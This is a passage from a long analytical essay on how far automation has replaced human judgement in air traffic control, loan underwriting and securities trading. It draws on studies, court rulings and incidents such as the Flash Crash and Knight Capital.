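SMART assists controllers, who remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described its main benefit in April. He said controllers now learn of a conflict about 15 minutes ahead, while the software would allow a small route change an hour and a half or two hours ahead.

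Traffic managers already plan hours ahead, and the 15 minutes applies only to conflicts between particular aircraft, so the comparison is a little misleading. Predicting those conflicts two hours ahead is also very hard, because an aircraft that takes off one minute late will be 7.5 nautical miles behind its predicted position, which is more than the separation standard. Software can predict that a sector will be crowded at four o'clock and thin out the traffic, but it can't guarantee that two given airliners will pass 5 miles apart, so a person or a machine still has to separate them during the flight.

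The first results are small. By 10 November SMART had helped to find new routes for 180 flights, fewer than four a day. According to FAA figures reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), each new route saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. These averages cover only the flights that SMART helped to reroute, so we can't tell from them whether other flights lost time to make room. The figures also leave out recommendations that local managers rejected.

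Air Space Intelligence has worked with airlines for longer. Since 2021, Alaska Airlines dispatchers have chosen among routes suggested by its Flyways software, which the airline says saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year (Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*). The FAA has to choose between companies, while an airline dispatcher optimises only one company's flights, and Reuters reports that airlines have privately worried about how the agency will decide whose flights to move. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a Senate hearing that the agency should manage this itself and not let airlines "simply schedule however they want". If SMART grows as planned, it may take more decisions away from airline schedulers than from controllers.

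### Duffy, the union and the critics

Duffy answered "hell no" when asked whether he would have AI manage the airspace instead of controllers, according to Travel Tomorrow (2026). A later secretary could drop this political promise.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has neither endorsed nor attacked SMART. It said it had no part in the design, testing or implementation and so couldn't judge the effect on its members (NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026)). That is a poor start for a tool whose advice reaches its members' workplaces. By contrast, the supplier of Flyways worked closely with Alaska Airlines to build it, but the airline's dispatchers were still sceptical.

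Dave Riley, who retired from the FAA in 2020 after more than 20 years, told NPR that SMART would be "another tool in the toolbox". He isn't worried about AI going rogue, because people will still keep the aircraft apart. He objects that the software will do little about the shortage of controllers.

On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress, concerned about safety, asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it had explained how it had tested the software and trained the staff. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards for expanding SMART nationwide. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of the centres that control high-altitude and long-distance traffic, without addressing those questions. If the evaluation began with the launch, the FAA expanded the system before the evaluation had finished. That risk is tolerable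 for advice that local managers can refuse, but it would not be for software that separated aircraft.

### Maastricht and Project Bluebird

Some European work aims to automate separation itself. The Maastricht centre of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. Its controllers already send many instructions to cockpits as text, which removes one practical obstacle to automation because software doesn't need to speak to the pilot. The centre's ARGOS programme has been developing software that would in time handle simple flights by itself and leave complicated ones to controllers.

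Breast screening divides the work in the same way, with software clearing the normal mammograms, but this is harder to do in the air. One woman's mammogram has no effect on another's, whereas a simple flight becomes complicated when a storm pushes other aircraft into its path. The controller then has to work around an aircraft she hasn't been handling, or take it over.

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. Since 2021 it has built a digital twin of part of the country's airspace, which is a simulation that reproduces real traffic and lets AI agents give the instructions. Its more recent work tests the agents on the regulated simulator course that trainee controllers take, with human instructors judging the agents' performance.

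That is a sensible test because the profession already trusts the standard. But a human trainee who passes the course still spends many months handling live traffic beside an instructor before working alone. The project plans a weaker next step, shadow trials, in which the software receives live data and proposes instructions while human controllers handle the aircraft. These trials can't fully show how the traffic would have developed if pilots had followed the software, just as researchers studying bail can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done.

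### Why speed has not removed the controller

Controllers can meet the short deadlines because the whole system is designed around human reaction times. Separation distances are generous, sectors are small enough for one controller or a pair, and traffic managers limit the number of aircraft. These measures reduce capacity. A private firm with a faster rival would be under pressure to recover it, but an airline that dislikes the FAA's service can't buy another one in American airspace. The lack of competition explains why automation has been slow, though it would not stop a government from automating if it were convinced the software was safer.

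Convincing a regulator that an automatic system is safe is the harder problem, because collisions are so rare. To be 95% sure that the system causes fewer than one collision per 100 million flight hours, a regulator would need it to handle about 300 million hours without one, by a standard statistical rule. American controllers handle roughly 45,000 flights a day. If each lasts two hours, reaching that total would take all of the country's traffic for about nine years. By comparison, the Swedish breast screening trial counted 175 interval cancers among about 106,000 women.

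Researchers can count near misses, which are far more common than collisions, and run millions of simulated flights. Both help, but simulated flights contain only the problems that someone thought to include. In April 2014 the flight plan of a U-2 spy plane overloaded the computer at the Los Angeles control centre. The software misread the plan as a low-altitude flight and used up its memory working out how to keep the plane clear of other traffic. Controllers had to stop departures across the region.

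Certification adds to this burden because aviation regulators are used to software whose behaviour engineers can trace from written requirements to code, and a neural network lacks that trail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The agency places software that acts without human supervision at a higher level, for which its methods are less developed.

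Mixed traffic is a weaker obstacle to automation than it used to be. A sector may contain an airliner that accepts text instructions, a military jet and a small aeroplane with only a radio, and one of the pilots may have an accent that others find hard to follow. Twenty years ago no computer could have talked to all of them. Current AI can hold a spoken conversation, so the main remaining problem is proving that it never misunderstands an altitude.

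### Taking over when the system fails

The last reason for keeping controllers is that someone must take over when the machines fail. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is a poor plan if the machine does the work the rest of the time. She argued that designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, and then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

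- Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched for a few years is no longer an expert.
- People can't keep their attention on a screen where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
- A person who takes over needs to know the current situation, and building up that knowledge takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was going on.
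- The first people to supervise an automated system learned the work by doing it. Their successors won't have.

She concluded that the most reliable systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training. Her conclusion fits controllers closely. They call their knowledge of the traffic "the picture" and get a briefing before taking over a sector. If an automatic system failed with fifteen aircraft in the sector, the controller would have to build the picture in seconds.

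The psychologists Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported in 2005 that controllers in a simulator were more likely to notice a conflict without a detection aid than with a usually reliable one that had missed it. Radiologists reading mammograms made the same kind of mistake.

American controllers were severely tested as a fallback on 13 November 2026, when a flood of data on an old FAA network disrupted radar feeds and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. It was the first nationwide ground stop since January 2023 and the second since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely, according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Controllers could still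 track aircraft and talk to them because enough radar feeds and radios kept working.

SMART played no part in the failure, because it doesn't feed the control system. The controllers coped partly because the ground stop kept new aircraft from adding to their work, and partly because they were doing a harder version of what they had done that morning. Controllers who had spent years watching software separate aircraft would have had the same radios but much less practice. They might also have had more than 3,500 aircraft, since a main reason to automate separation is to fit more of them into each sector than a person can handle. Aircraft in flight can't pause while people take over, whereas stock exchanges can halt trading. A breast screening site that returns to full human reading faces a similar jump in work, but its mammograms can wait a few days.

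The ironies don't prove that automatic separation is impossible. Airline pilots have relied on autopilots for decades and keep their skills partly through regular simulator sessions. This isn't always enough. In 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 stalled their aircraft after the autopilot switched off, and it crashed. Designers could also replace the human fallback with a second, independent program, as NASA proposed. TCAS is already a small fallback of this kind. A second program would avoid Bainbridge's problem but make certification harder, because the regulator would have to trust both programs and the switch between them.

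### Does the shortage push towards automation?

The FAA employs around 11,000 controllers and hopes eventually to have 12,563, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*, which leaves it about 1,560 short. Under its earlier target of 14,633, the gap would be about 3,630, so the lower target cuts the calculated shortage by more than half. NPR reports that many controllers work mandatory overtime.

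Staffing is improving from a low level. The FAA hired 20% more controllers in 2025 than in 2024, and Travel Tomorrow reports that numbers are at their highest in six years. But a recruit usually needs two to three years to qualify fully, most must start before they turn 31, and controllers have to retire at 56.

A shortage of controllers gives the FAA a reason to want automation, as it did after the mass dismissals of 1981. But it doesn't make the software easier to certify, and training a controller takes far less time than the FAA's past software projects have taken, so the FAA has responded mainly by hiring. The shortage does affect what the FAA automates first. SMART's 200 data streams include the number of controllers on duty, so the software can steer traffic away from understaffed sectors. This makes the shortage easier to manage and leaves every decision about separating aircraft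 with the controllers on duty.

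## Lending: from loan officers to automatic approval

Unlike air traffic controllers, banks have time to make decisions but face competition. Their staff could take a week over a loan application, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere. Lenders have automated far more of their decisions than air traffic control has. They have automated some kinds of loan more than others, and the differences help to show what people still add.

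### One borrower, three loans

Imagine a baker who owns a small shop and applies for a credit card, a mortgage and a business loan.

The decision on the card is fully automated. She fills in a form on the bank's website, and software checks her identity, fetches her borrowing record from a credit agency, estimates how likely she is to repay, and compares the estimate with the bank's cut-offs. She gets an answer and a credit limit within seconds, usually before anyone at the bank has seen her application.

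A mortgage takes weeks. In the United States, the lender's staff collect the borrower's tax returns and bank statements and enter the figures into an automated underwriting system. Underwriting means deciding whether a loan is worth the risk. The two main systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that Congress set up to buy mortgages from lenders. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) report in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* that about two-thirds of new American mortgages in 2023 went through these systems. In the 1990s Freddie Mac's system rated most loans either "accept" or "caution", and a human underwriter reviewed the "caution" loans and could still approve them. People also check that the documents are genuine, because the software can't detect that someone has typed in a false income.

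Small-business loans depend most on a person's judgement, because small shops publish no accounts. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2025) describes a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. Its AI examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

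### From a score to an answer

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. A lender turns the score into a probability of default by checking what share of past borrowers with the same score stopped paying.

Suppose the card company earns $200 from a customer who pays and loses $3,800 on one who defaults. It breaks even on applicants with a 5% chance of default, because among 100 of them, the $19,000 earned from the 95 who pay equals the loss on the five who default. The simplest policy is to approve only applicants below 5%.

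The company might do better by paying someone to review applicants near the cut-off. Suppose each review costs $50, which is within the range of $40 to $70 per car loan application given in *Automated Loan Decisioning*, by the software vendor dotData. Suppose also that the reviewer spots half of the applicants who would default and never rejects a good one.

| Chance of default | Expected profit if approved unseen | Expected profit if a person reviews | Best choice |
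|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $160 | $129 | Approve automatically |
| 4% | $40 | $66 | Send to a person |
| 6% | –$40 | $24 | Send to a person |
| 10% | –$200 | –$60 | Refuse automatically |

With these figures, the company should have people review applications with a default risk between about 2.6% and 7.1% and let software decide the rest. This range depends on the reviewer's skill and the size of the loan. If the reviewer spots only a quarter of future defaulters, no application is worth $50 of her time. If the profits and losses are 20 times as large, as they might be for a business loan, a $500 review is worthwhile for every applicant with a risk between 1.3% and 8.3%.

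A lender can also use the score to set a price. Suppose money costs the lender 5% a year and it loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults. To break even over a year, it must charge 7.1% interest to a group with a 2% default rate and 14.1% to a group with an 8% default rate. If the law caps interest at 12%, the lender has to refuse everyone with more than a 6.25% chance of default.

### Mortgage software in the 1990s

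Credit scoring began with small loans. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company, now called FICO, that sold lenders formulas for rating applicants. It introduced a general-purpose score in 1989, and in 1992 Freddie Mac published a study showing that such scores predicted mortgage defaults well.

Mortgage lenders became interested in automation when interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993 and homeowners rushed to replace their old loans with cheaper ones. Lenders could not keep up, and approved loans took two months on average to complete. Countrywide, a large lender that was short of qualified underwriters, introduced a system in 1993 with rules that copied its experts' decisions. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, released in 1995, used rules based on statistics about past loans. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first mostly automated the existing manual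 guidelines.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used this difference to separate the effect of new rules from that of automation. They compared early users of the two systems, who had mostly chosen the system of the company that already bought their loans. Loan Prospector's users made about 10% more mortgages over 2.5 times the borrower's income. Loan Prospector sometimes accepted borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72% of their income, whereas manual guidelines usually set the limit at 36%. House prices also rose faster in areas where Loan Prospector's users had a larger share of the market.

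Automation itself had a modest effect, with early users taking only about four days less than similar lenders from application to completion. The main change was in how much people could borrow, and it spread quickly because many lenders now followed the same few sets of rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in different places moved together more closely as a result. A faulty rule could spread the same way, while a careless underwriter affects only her own files.

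### What the lenders that waited lost

Lenders were slow to adopt the new systems. In the first half of 1997, lenders used them for less than a quarter of eligible loans, partly because an approval from Loan Prospector (LP) cost about $400 in 1995. One lender said, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Use rose sharply in 1998, when another wave of refinancing would have forced lenders without the software to hire underwriters quickly, and reached just over 60% by 2001.

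The evidence on what lenders lost by staying with manual underwriting is indirect. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn 2003), a paper by Freddie Mac researchers, cites a Fannie Mae estimate that automated systems cut the cost of making a loan by up to $1,500. Both companies were selling such systems, so the estimate may be too high. These lenders also could not sell some loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which bought those loans only if their own systems had approved them.

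In markets where lenders set prices by risk, a lender could also lose its best customers, and start losing money, because a competitor got better at judging risk. If the two groups of borrowers, with 2% and 8% default rates, are equally large, a lender that can't tell them apart breaks even by charging everyone 10.5%. A rival with a good scoring model offers the safer group 8%, and they leave. If the first lender keeps charging 10.5%, it loses about $33 on every $1,000 it lends to the risky group that remains.

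*The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* followed a large car finance company as it adopted automated scoring, and estimated that profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from lending more to safe ones. The estimate covers one lender, and part of its gain may have come from greater efficiency rather than at its competitors' expense.

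Automation was most useful for easy cases. Passmore and Sparks (1997), in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, argued that it made low-risk applicants cheaper to process but might not help much with high-risk ones. According to *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, people still usually handled the riskier subprime mortgages that year. The systems also couldn't assess applicants with little or no credit history.

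### Underwriters against software

Lenders could have adopted software because it was cheap, even if it made worse decisions than people. Several studies have tested this directly.

The Freddie Mac researchers Gates, Perry and Zorn studied nearly 1,000 mortgages that a large lender made in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing programme. They compared human underwriters' ratings with Loan Prospector's and followed the loans until mid-2001. They report the results for the 1995 version. The last column of the table shows how often borrowers fell 90 days behind, relative to an average of 1 for all the loans.

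| Ratings | Share of loans | Rate of falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Software accepted, people were cautious | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| People accepted, software was cautious | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Both were cautious | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the two disagreed, the software was right far more often. The underwriters' ratings gave Freddie Mac almost no information about these borrowers. Loans the underwriters accepted had a combined rate of 1.03, slightly worse than the 0.96 for loans they had doubts about. The rate was 0.21 for loans the software accepted and 1.63 for those it did not accept.

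The 2000 version accepted 87% of the same loans, and the loans it flagged as risky went bad three times as often as the average. Freddie Mac was testing its own product, on loans from a single programme. Every applicant in the sample had received a loan, so the study has no data on people the lender had turned away, the same gap that makes bail decisions hard to evaluate.

Gates and colleagues ran mortgage applications from 2002 through successive versions of the software, which critics had feared would shut out poorer borrowers. The share accepted from low- and moderate-income households rose from 52% with the 1995 version to 83% with the 2002 version. These figures measure access to loans, not how well borrowers coped with them, and the looser rules also helped push up house prices. The Philadelphia Fed (2022) concluded that automated underwriting seems to reduce racial discrimination in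 mortgage lending without ending it.

The strongest comparison of human and automated underwriting comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes an experiment by one of the ten largest American car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters. The company randomly assigned each application to the software or a person. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced some 140,000 loans.

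Loans made by the software were 10.2% more profitable, and borrowers defaulted on them 6.8% less often. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex and risky ones. This is evidence against the usual view that software should take the routine cases and people the difficult ones. Complex loans were those whose outcome was hard to predict from the data, and the underwriters seem to have struggled to combine many numbers.

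The underwriters also had a motive to be generous, because they were bidding against other lenders for each loan. The company imposed tougher terms on risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win a risky customer could offer a loan just under that limit at an attractive rate. Three years later, the default rate on loans in that range was 8 percentage points lower for those the software had made than for those the underwriters had made.

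The software's loans also carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. The figures are per loan, so the company's total profit may have risen by less than 10.2% if the higher rates reduced its number of customers.

Another study suggests that even risky mortgages don't always need a human underwriter. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) examined what happened when the Federal Housing Administration, a US agency that insures mortgages, changed its rules in a way that increased reliance on algorithms. The economist Sarah Khoei cites the paper's finding that defaults did not rise.

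### When lenders may overrule the machine

These comparisons are between people and software. A lender can also let people override the software's recommendations, but in the research on overrides, this worked for only about a tenth of the bail judges.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used a credit platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The other half continued to see only the machine's figures.

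Companies with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably, but the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms that had neither public accounts nor social media profiles. The slider made no difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts. A supplier who has dealt with a small workshop for ten years knows things that no database contains, but that advantage seems to shrink once enough information about the workshop is online.

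The slider had a different effect when suppliers were competing for the same customer. Those with the slider took on worse credit risks but later received more orders. This may have been a sensible trade-off, since the model was built only to predict late payment and the suppliers also cared about sales. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales covered the later losses. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

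More recent studies use stronger AI and find the same mixture. The Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied relied on loan officers until 2020, then let AI decide every application without human review from 2021 to mid-2023. After that, it hired new loan officers to make the final decisions. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. The AI's predictions hadn't become bad, but under the cap it rejected so many applicants that it held back the company's growth.

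The new officers often overruled the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's recommended terms would have earned. On average the officers did slightly worse, by 0.5% of the amount lent, but they did better on 52% of the loans. The comparison covers only loans that officers approved, so it leaves out any losses they avoided by turning down bad loans.

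Officers contributed most when their notes contained information that was hard to put in a database, such as that the applicant's family would help to repay or why a supplier had sued him. They contributed less when they were tired, when the file was complicated, when they knew the applicant personally, and when they had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. They also contributed less late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. After the company began to judge officers explicitly on defaults in July 2024, personal ties reduced their contribution by less, but tiredness and complicated files reduced it by more.

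A field experiment by Tian Lu and other researchers suggests that loan officers review an algorithm's recommendations better when they can see the factors behind them. Lu describes the experiment in an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Officers who saw the factors didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases for disagreeing, especially when its reasons seemed to contradict one another. They turned away fewer good applicants, with no significant rise in bad loans. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The interview gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was.

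### Reasons, scores and the right to a person

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants in the United States to specific reasons, but American law doesn't require a person to be involved. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to name the main factors, such as too much existing debt, rather than simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Software can produce that list by calculating which facts lowered the score most, so lenders can still automate refusals, though the rule discourages them from using models they can't explain.

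European law goes further. TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts how a German bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle on such decisions, which applies even if the borrower never objects.

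The judgment stops a bank from employing a clerk to confirm every score and claiming that a human decided. But it sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". A bank can comply in two ways. It can give its staff other evidence and let them depart from the score, or it can rely on an exception in Article 22, such as the one for decisions necessary for a contract, and offer a human review to anyone who asks. The second option is cheaper and leaves the first decision to the software.

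The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive builds on the second option. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer, even if a person is also involved. The borrower can then demand three things:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
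- a chance to put her own point of view to the lender
- a review of the assessment and of the decision on the loan.

Where this right applies, a lender that refuses an application must tell the borrower about it. The directive covers consumer credit such as cards and personal loans. It doesn't cover the baker's business loan, and a separate directive covers mortgages.

The rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, but a directive takes full effect only through national laws, and many governments are late. On 1 October the European Commission gave 16 countries, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, two months to complete their laws (Jornal Económico, *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros*, 2026). Austria has implemented the directive in its Consumer Credit Act 2026 (Handelsverband, *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, 2026). Spain missed the November date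 (Qué!, *Ley de crédito al consumo*, 2026). In countries without such a law, borrowers generally can't enforce the directive against a private bank, though they still have their rights under the GDPR.

Even where the right is in force, it probably won't lead to humans making many more of the decisions. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 card applications a day and refuses 3,000. If 2% of those refused ask for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take ten hours a day, which is work for one or two employees. They would reconsider 0.6% of all applications, and the software alone would decide the rest. The legal scholar Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, also doubts that these guarantees will help consumers much.

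The reviews could still help when a borrower gives the reviewer information the software didn't have, such as proof that the agency confused her with someone else or that she has just signed a permanent contract. A reviewer who sees only the same data and the same score has little reason to reach a different answer, and the research on underwriters suggests that she would often be wrong if she did. Article 18 doesn't require lenders to publish how often reviews change the outcome, which would show whether the reviewers affect decisions. Reviews also don't help people who received a loan they can't afford, since hardly anyone appeals against an approval.

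### Why people remain where information is scarce

Competition led lenders to automate decisions on standard loans because they could measure what each human decision was worth. A card company makes thousands of similar loans and learns within a year or two which ones went bad, so it can test software against its staff at a tolerable cost. An air traffic regulator would need years of flights to make the same comparison for collisions. The lender also bears most of the loss when it approves the wrong person, so it didn't have to persuade an insurer or a regulator that the software was safe before using it. When it wrongly refuses someone, the applicant bears the loss and the lender seldom finds out.

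Once a few lenders had better scores, the others had to follow or accept lower profits and riskier borrowers. This pressure hasn't been equally strong everywhere. Khoei notes that some lenders automate most of their decisions while others still rely mainly on people, and asks why, given the evidence for automation. One possible reason is that a model trained on past loans can fail when conditions change suddenly, as they did in the pandemic, so a lender may want to keep experienced staff for those times.

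Automation saved lenders a great deal of work but didn't remove all the jobs. By 2003 Freddie Mac's system was processing 40,000 applications a day. An underwriter handles 80 to 120 applications a month, according to dotData, so doing that work by hand would take roughly 8,400 people. Lenders still need staff to sell loans, verify documents and deal with exceptions, which means many mortgage workers don't decide who gets a loan.

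The decisions still left to people are mostly about borrowers whom the data describe poorly. A banker who visits a bakery may see queues at the door or an oven about to fail, and on a large loan the visit is worth an hour of her time. Her advantage comes from that information, not from the difficulty of the case, since the car lender's software beat people on complex loans when both used the same file. The advantage isn't permanent, because suppliers in the slider experiment had none with private firms that were on social media. European lenders may keep it longer with consumers, because the new directive doesn't let them use social networks to assess borrowers.

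## Securities trading: where people became too slow

A few seconds rarely matter in lending, but a firm can lose a share trade because a rival's order arrived a few millionths of a second earlier. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades between buyers and sellers, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). The main markets are now almost entirely electronic, and nobody looks at individual trades.

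### From the floor to the matching engine

The table compares what happened to a customer's order to buy 500 shares in a large American company on the New York Stock Exchange in the early 1970s with what happens to such an order today. The times are rough.

| Step | Trading floor | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the order | She phones her broker, who writes it down: a minute or two | She taps a screen: under a second |
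| Checking it | The broker looks at her account: seconds to minutes | Software checks her money and the order's size and price: thousandths of a second or less |
| Reaching the market | A clerk wires the order to the floor, and a floor broker carries it to the post where that share trades: minutes | Software chooses an exchange and sends the order: thousandths of a second |
| Agreeing a price | The floor broker bargains by voice and gesture: seconds | The exchange's computer, the matching engine, pairs it with the best waiting offer: millionths of a second |
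| Reporting back | Clerks write slips and phone the broker: minutes | Messages go to both sides: thousandths of a second |

Before 2006, an order to buy at the current price took about ten seconds to execute on the New York Stock Exchange. After the exchange automated more of the work that year, execution took less than one second.

Matching engines now work faster than people can follow. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, analyzed more than a year of data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange. Its engine often processes consecutive transactions less than a microsecond (a millionth of a second) apart. In busy moments it sends out a packet of new price data every 7.5 microseconds, and one trading system in the study takes about one microsecond to update its picture of the market. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flashing light. At that rate, the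 exchange could send more than 26,000 packets in that time, so a person approving a trade might be approving a price that no longer exists.

Little was lost by removing human judgement from this step. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 laboratory experiment in which computer traders that bid at random, but could not trade at a loss, allocated goods almost as efficiently as human traders. Most of that efficiency came from the rules of the market.

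People still make larger decisions before automated trading begins. A pension fund manager may decide to buy 200,000 shares and choose a program to do it. The program splits this "parent" order into hundreds of small "child" orders and decides when and where to send each one, without her approving them individually.

### A race worth two pounds

Much of today's trading involves market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread. They risk losing money if news changes the share's value before they can change their offers.

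In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim compared two products that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. The two prices move together over a minute but not over a thousandth of a second, because one moves first and the other is briefly out of date. A firm that sees the gap can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one. People were already too slow to do this in 2005. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) that year and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed.

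The profit from each gap stayed about the same over those years, even as competition shortened the time available to capture it. Budish and his co-authors put the total at about $75 million a year for this one pair of products. Each firm therefore had to keep buying faster equipment, such as microwave links between cities and computers next door to the exchange, just to keep up with its competitors.

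Aquilina and colleagues measured how common such races are. Ordinary market data show only successful orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner usually beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

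A trading firm can lose money by being second. For example, a market maker offers 400 shares at £10.00. The price of index futures rises, and every fast firm's software calculates that the share is now worth £10.005. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while a rival sends an order to buy. If the rival's order arrives first, the market maker sells the shares for £2 less than they are worth.

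- If the cancellation arrives first, the market maker loses nothing.
- If it arrives eight microseconds after the rival's order, the market maker has sold shares worth £4,002 for £4,000 and lost £2.
- If a third firm tried to buy as well and came a microsecond too late, it gets nothing, although it paid for the same cables.

The average race in the London data was worth about £2. At 537 races a day in each of 100 shares, that comes to about £27 million over a year of 250 trading days. A market maker that lost a tenth of those races would lose about £2.7 million a year. A person using a mouse would be late by at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin.

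Market makers recover these losses by widening the spread, so other investors pay for the race. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. That is small for any one investor, and electronic trading is much cheaper overall than trading through people was. But most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds, so investors probably gained very little from the later race. The London data are now eleven years old, and firms have become faster since.

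### Strategies, limits and kill switches

People at trading firms now work before and after the trade. They choose the strategies and write or approve the programs. They set limits on order size, on how far an order's price may be from the market price, and on how much the firm may hold or lose. They also watch screens and can use a kill switch, which cancels a program's open orders and blocks new ones. This puts a human on the loop for the system as a whole, but not for any single trade.

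On 6 May 2010, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report, which says the company had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if 80,000 did, 7,200. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so the rule, which looked cautious in a calm market, let the program sell faster in the panic.

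The price of the contract fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, the fastest firms in the market, bought some of the contracts at first, then sold to reduce their holdings, often using up the last buy orders at each price. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these firms made the crash worse but did not cause it. By 2:45:28 the market had less than 1% of the buy orders that had been waiting that morning. The exchange's computer automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed. Individual shares kept falling for longer. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

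Thirteen minutes would have been long enough for a person to step in. The program ignored the price, so only its owner could have judged that the price had become absurd, but an automatic pause ended the fall in the futures. The old New York trading floor had relied on a named person at such moments, the "specialist" in charge of a share, who had a strict duty to keep trading when others would not. Patrick Healy, a former trading executive at Bear Stearns, told InvestmentNews in *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* that a specialist who failed in this duty "got canned". Electronic market makers, by contrast, could withdraw their offers.

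At Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, people did step in, but they made things worse. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, reports that in late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that program on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function that told the old program to stop once an order was complete, without retesting the program.

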